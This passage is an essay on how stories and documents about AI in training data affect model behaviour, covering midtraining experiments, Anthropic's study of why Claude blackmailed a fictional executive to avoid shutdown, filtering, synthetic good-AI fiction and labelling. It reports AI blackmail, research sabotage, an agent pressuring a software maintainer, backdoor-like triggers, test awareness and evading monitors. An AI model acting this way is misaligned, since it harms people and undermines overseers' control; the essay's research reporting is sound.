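In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested how easily later training could override such documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice, and tested them on cases in which the approaches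 conflicted. Among models with about 110 billion parameters, the one that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the one that had read about maximising profit chose profit 92 percent of the time.

Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with examples favouring the other approach cut those figures to 13 and 46 percent, even though the documents had run to 190 million tokens. What the models had read about AI therefore largely determined their behaviour when the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, but had much less influence when a few of those examples contradicted it. Post-training for a commercial chatbot includes many examples of an assistant behaving well, so it should be able to outweigh a lot of text about Skynet in the situations it covers.

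The documents did have some influence beyond the examples. In another version of the experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. Having read about the charter raised the large model's compliance with the other two rules from 19 to 53 percent. What a model said about the charter was a poor guide to whether it followed it. The model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still explain it, and endorsed it about as often as the model that still obeyed it.

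## Removing, adding or labelling stories about AI

Starting with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic has trained its models partly on invented documents about well-behaved AI, including fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigated why earlier versions of Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, and how it stopped the blackmail.

### Why Claude blackmailed people

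The tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study that tested models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the same figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

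The researchers had designed the situation to elicit bad behaviour, and at the time Anthropic had seen nothing like it in real use. Anthropic (2026) later cited a similar real incident. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published an attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or training in other skills might have had a harmful side effect. The third possibility was a gap in the safety training, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They mostly blame the gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acts alone and can send emails.

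They also found that misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning, and they take this as evidence against the first two explanations. The evidence is stronger against the first than the second, because this training used only exercises aimed at harmless behaviour and so did not test the effect of training in coding or mathematics.

In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still high under its own name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like the kind of AI likely to appear in one. The name Claude partly restores the character the model learned in post-training.

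To change those expectations, they had a pretrained model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In separate runs, models that were better behaved before reinforcement learning because of documents about the constitution remained better behaved throughout it.

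Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but this is an inference. They did not remove science fiction from a model's training or trace a threat to a particular story. Good stories could have taught Claude how to handle a situation its safety training had missed, regardless of what it had learned from bad ones. Claude could also have learned about blackmail from thrillers about people.

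Even the benefit of the good stories is hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the comparison model skipped the extra stage instead of training on other stories. OpenAI found that documents about badly behaved AI often helped as much as documents about well-behaved AI, so stories about villains might also have reduced the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories matter. They wrote some to show good "mental health", with characters who set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

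### What the headlines left out

Most headlines dropped the uncertainty. Ars Technica left "most likely" out of its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), but quoted it in the article. TechCrunch's headline, preserved in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, presented the cause as Anthropic's firm conclusion. The Next Web illustrated the theory with Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL, though no experiment connected the blackmail to either. It acknowledged near the end of the article that it was hard to say whether the explanation was complete.

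Anthropic encouraged these headlines. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's post on X, which gave the original source of the behaviour as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The post makes a firmer claim than the technical article, and a broader one, because internet text includes news reports and safety researchers' essays.

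The Next Web also credited stories with Claude's results on the blackmail test. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version of the article. But Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards, yet in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are therefore weak evidence that stories prevent blackmail.

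Other kinds of training did at least as well as stories, as this table of the company's experiments shows.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Constitution documents with some stories | Over 300 million | Over 60% | 25% |

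The last row covers only blackmail and a different set of models, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the others. Still, the advice conversations, in which a user has the dilemma and Claude explains what it would be right to do, achieved a lot with very little text. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that OpenAI also got broad improvements by rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably start with these methods and leave the stories until later.

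### Filtering

The most direct way to deal with text about hostile machines is to delete it from the corpus before pretraining. Transformer lists science fiction, safety papers and news coverage as candidates for removal, and says its own article would have to go too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on filtered text chose fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on unfiltered text. Transformer also cites the encouraging precedent that models are less likely to provide dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons if developers remove the relevant text.

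Information about weapons is easier to remove, however, because instructions for making a nerve agent are specialised knowledge, while lying, threatening and trying to stay alive are common in novels. The science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that knowing how to be good implies knowing how to be bad, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out bad behaviour anyway.

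Filters also make mistakes. Minder and colleagues used a program to score web documents for harmfulness and then audited 975 that it had placed in the most severe category. Only 2.7 percent belonged there, and 61 percent were benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and records of who owns a web address. Their program scored harmful content in general, whereas a filter for hostile machines would have to judge plots. Such a filter could easily confuse *The Iron Giant* with *The Terminator*, since both feature an armed robot and a nuclear missile.

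Filters can also miss documents. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 percent of the problematic examples, which is hard when fans have described the same film in thousands of different ways.

There is a stronger case for removing a narrower kind of text. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that developers should filter out discussions of the security measures they use against misbehaving models, because a model that had to work out for itself how to evade them would make more mistakes and people could catch it. In a related example from Transformer, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10 percent of the time in some evaluations that it was being tested, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it over 80 percent of the time, probably because its training had included similar tests. Westover's argument is about what a model knows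 and does not depend on it imitating anybody, so it would justify removing a technical report on monitoring but not *2001*.

### Adding favourable stories

The largest public attempt to add good stories began as a joke. The AI Futures Project wrote in an essay that if bad stories could make AI bad, a million good ones should solve the problem. Aaron Silverbook, who runs an "AI fiction publishing house", then offered to produce several thousand such novels, and the blogger Scott Siskind, who had helped write the essay, gave him $5,000. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes Siskind's announcement of the grant.

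Aaron Silverbook's company is called Hyperstition. As *Machining Friction* explains, the philosopher Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit used this word for fictions that become real because people repeat and believe them. In the company's first progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook announced 5,000 AI-written novels, most of them based on existing plots, with a helpful AI that "doesn't turn evil in the third act". He borrowed plots because models writing fiction were bad at stopping at the right point and lost track of plot threads. To add variety, he gave the model three random entries for each book from TV Tropes, a catalogue of plot devices.

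The second collection avoids AI. Its 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, are about angelic beings who help humanity in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. A developer can tell a model that it is one of these beings, and so avoid whatever the model has learned about robots. *Special Persona Training*, the project's second report, calls the first results "mildly positive". Plain, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories. The author suspected that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well, and suggested trying something closer to the toddlers' cartoon *CocoMelon*. The author also worried that telling a model it is an angel might confuse it.

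*Alignment Pretraining* found these two collections much less effective than documents written around its test questions. Anthropic's better results could have several explanations. Its stories often narrate why a character makes a decision, and the company's other experiments suggest that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps more than showing the behaviour alone. Anthropic also used more capable models and mixed many of its stories with documents about the constitution. Training one model on Anthropic's stories and an identical one on Hyperstition's would show whether the writing explains the difference in results.

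### Labelling

A third approach, conditional pretraining, keeps the hostile stories but labels them. A developer might put a tag for "harmful AI" in front of every summary of *The Terminator*, so that the model learns to associate Skynet's behaviour with the tag. When the model is in use, the developer steers it away from text that would carry the tag. According to Transformer, this has an advantage over filtering because a model can learn what tagged stories have in common and recognise similar untagged ones.

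Experiments on other kinds of text suggest that labelling can work. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers trained a model on documents labelled with their source addresses. When they began a prompt with Wikipedia's address, the model wrote less toxic text. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without such labels, but by a smaller amount. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scattering a warning marker through unsafe passages only. As the model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and avoids those likely to lead to the marker.

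Neither experiment labelled stories about machines, and insulting language is easier to recognise than a plan to deceive someone. Labelling also carries the same risk of errors as filtering, because a program has to sort the documents. Those errors do less damage, though, because a mislabelled safety data sheet stays in the corpus. Minder and colleagues took a related approach, keeping harmful documents and attaching moral comments to them.

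The main danger of labelling is that it might hide bad behaviour without removing it. Qureshi describes experiments in which the researcher Owain Evans trained models on harmful examples and then tried common remedies, such as mixing in good data. The models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original examples. One model, trained on harmful seafood recipes among normal ones, behaved well until somebody mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated conversation.

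Labelled stories could leave a similar trigger. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude took the blackmail test for the start of a drama, a model taught that villainous machines belong in dramas might still have blackmailed Kyle.

### Which machines make good examples

Removing stories about rebels and adding stories about obedient servants would be a mistake if Jack Williamson was right. His humanoids in "With Folded Hands" do harm by following their directive. A 2026 contest run by the company Hyperstition, for systems that write good fiction without human editing, produced a story with a similar problem. In "The Tallyman", a supernatural debt collector must take exactly what it is owed, although it seems to feel something like regret. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reads the collector as a chatbot trapped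 by rigid rules. On this reading, the story is a case for giving AI good values and more freedom instead of tighter rules.

One of Anthropic's experiments gives limited support to the case against pure obedience. The researchers had a model generate good examples under several different instructions, then removed the instructions before training. One instruction was simply to defer to human judgement. The most effective was to argue loudly against rules the model found unjust but leave the final decision to people. Data behaves much like this in "The Measure of a Man", where he openly refuses the procedure and lets a hearing decide.

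By the same standard, some of the kindest machines in fiction are poor examples. Murderbot protects its clients by choice, but only after secretly disabling the device that controls it. Asimov's Machines run the world well but conceal how. A program that sorted stories by whether the machine is friendly would keep both stories.

Tragic machines pose a different difficulty, because a model that trains on *R.U.R.* or *Ex Machina* gets the machine's grievance along with the audience's sympathy. On Dihal's view of slave revolts, that grievance could justify rebellion. Gwern noticed a similar theme in the contest entries, many of which could be read as allegories about powerless AI that deserves more autonomy, even when the plot had nothing to do with computers. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* reports that none of the judges had expected this. A Hacker News reader found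 no such message in "The Tallyman" and suspected that the critic was the one with the obsession. Even if Gwern is right about the stories, nobody has shown that they make a model more likely to resist its developers. Removing every sympathetic robot could also do harm by leaving a model with fewer examples of why cruelty is wrong.

Warnings may also be worth keeping, if OpenAI is right that familiarity with misalignment helps a model. Anthropic is more cautious, and its instructions for generating documents about the constitution allow criticism of it but forbid any example of Claude violating it, in case the model learns that it behaves this way. The two positions are compatible because a warning about an invented computer is not about Claude. A developer could keep *Colossus* in the training data and still leave out false reports of its own model launching missiles.

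### Who chooses the values

A company that writes stories for its models decides what counts as good behaviour. Anthropic's stories follow Anthropic's constitution. Hyperstition built each story in its second collection around three principles from the same constitution, which Hyperstition's report called "a decent starting place" and not a complete moral philosophy. A competitor of Anthropic that used the collection would therefore import some of Anthropic's values. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the effect of such choices can outlast later fine-tuning.

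Very few people make these choices. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on how stories about AI affect its behaviour. *Machining Friction*, written by an educator who entered the contest, supports the aim of better stories but calls for the imagined future to stay diverse and free of dogma and cliché. A company has good reasons to choose the values itself, because it can test the results and is responsible for the product. But it could publish the stories, as Hyperstition has, so that outsiders could check which values they teach and raise objections.

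### Whether authors should write differently

The Next Web concluded that Claude blackmailed Kyle "because we wrote the script". This conclusion puts a lot of responsibility on writers who never offered their work as training data. IFLScience's *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* mentions Anthropic's settlement with authors in the same context.

The AI Futures Project argues that authors should keep writing frightening stories about AI. If later experiments show that these stories do serious harm, it wants AI companies to clean their training data, because nobody could organise the whole world to stop discussing the subject. It compares trying to do so to riding in a self-driving car that takes its destination from the sum of all human text, and begging everyone never to write about Death Valley. A developer can remove or label thousands of books at once, far more than a novelist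 can keep out of the corpus by giving up a plot about a murderous computer.

The group's essay mentions a possible exception: research that describes a specific AI model misbehaving. One expert the group consulted was more concerned about this research because a later model might identify with the one described. Claude 4 had already done something like this when it took on the deceptive persona from Anthropic's published transcripts. Researchers who publish such transcripts therefore have more reason to be careful than novelists do.
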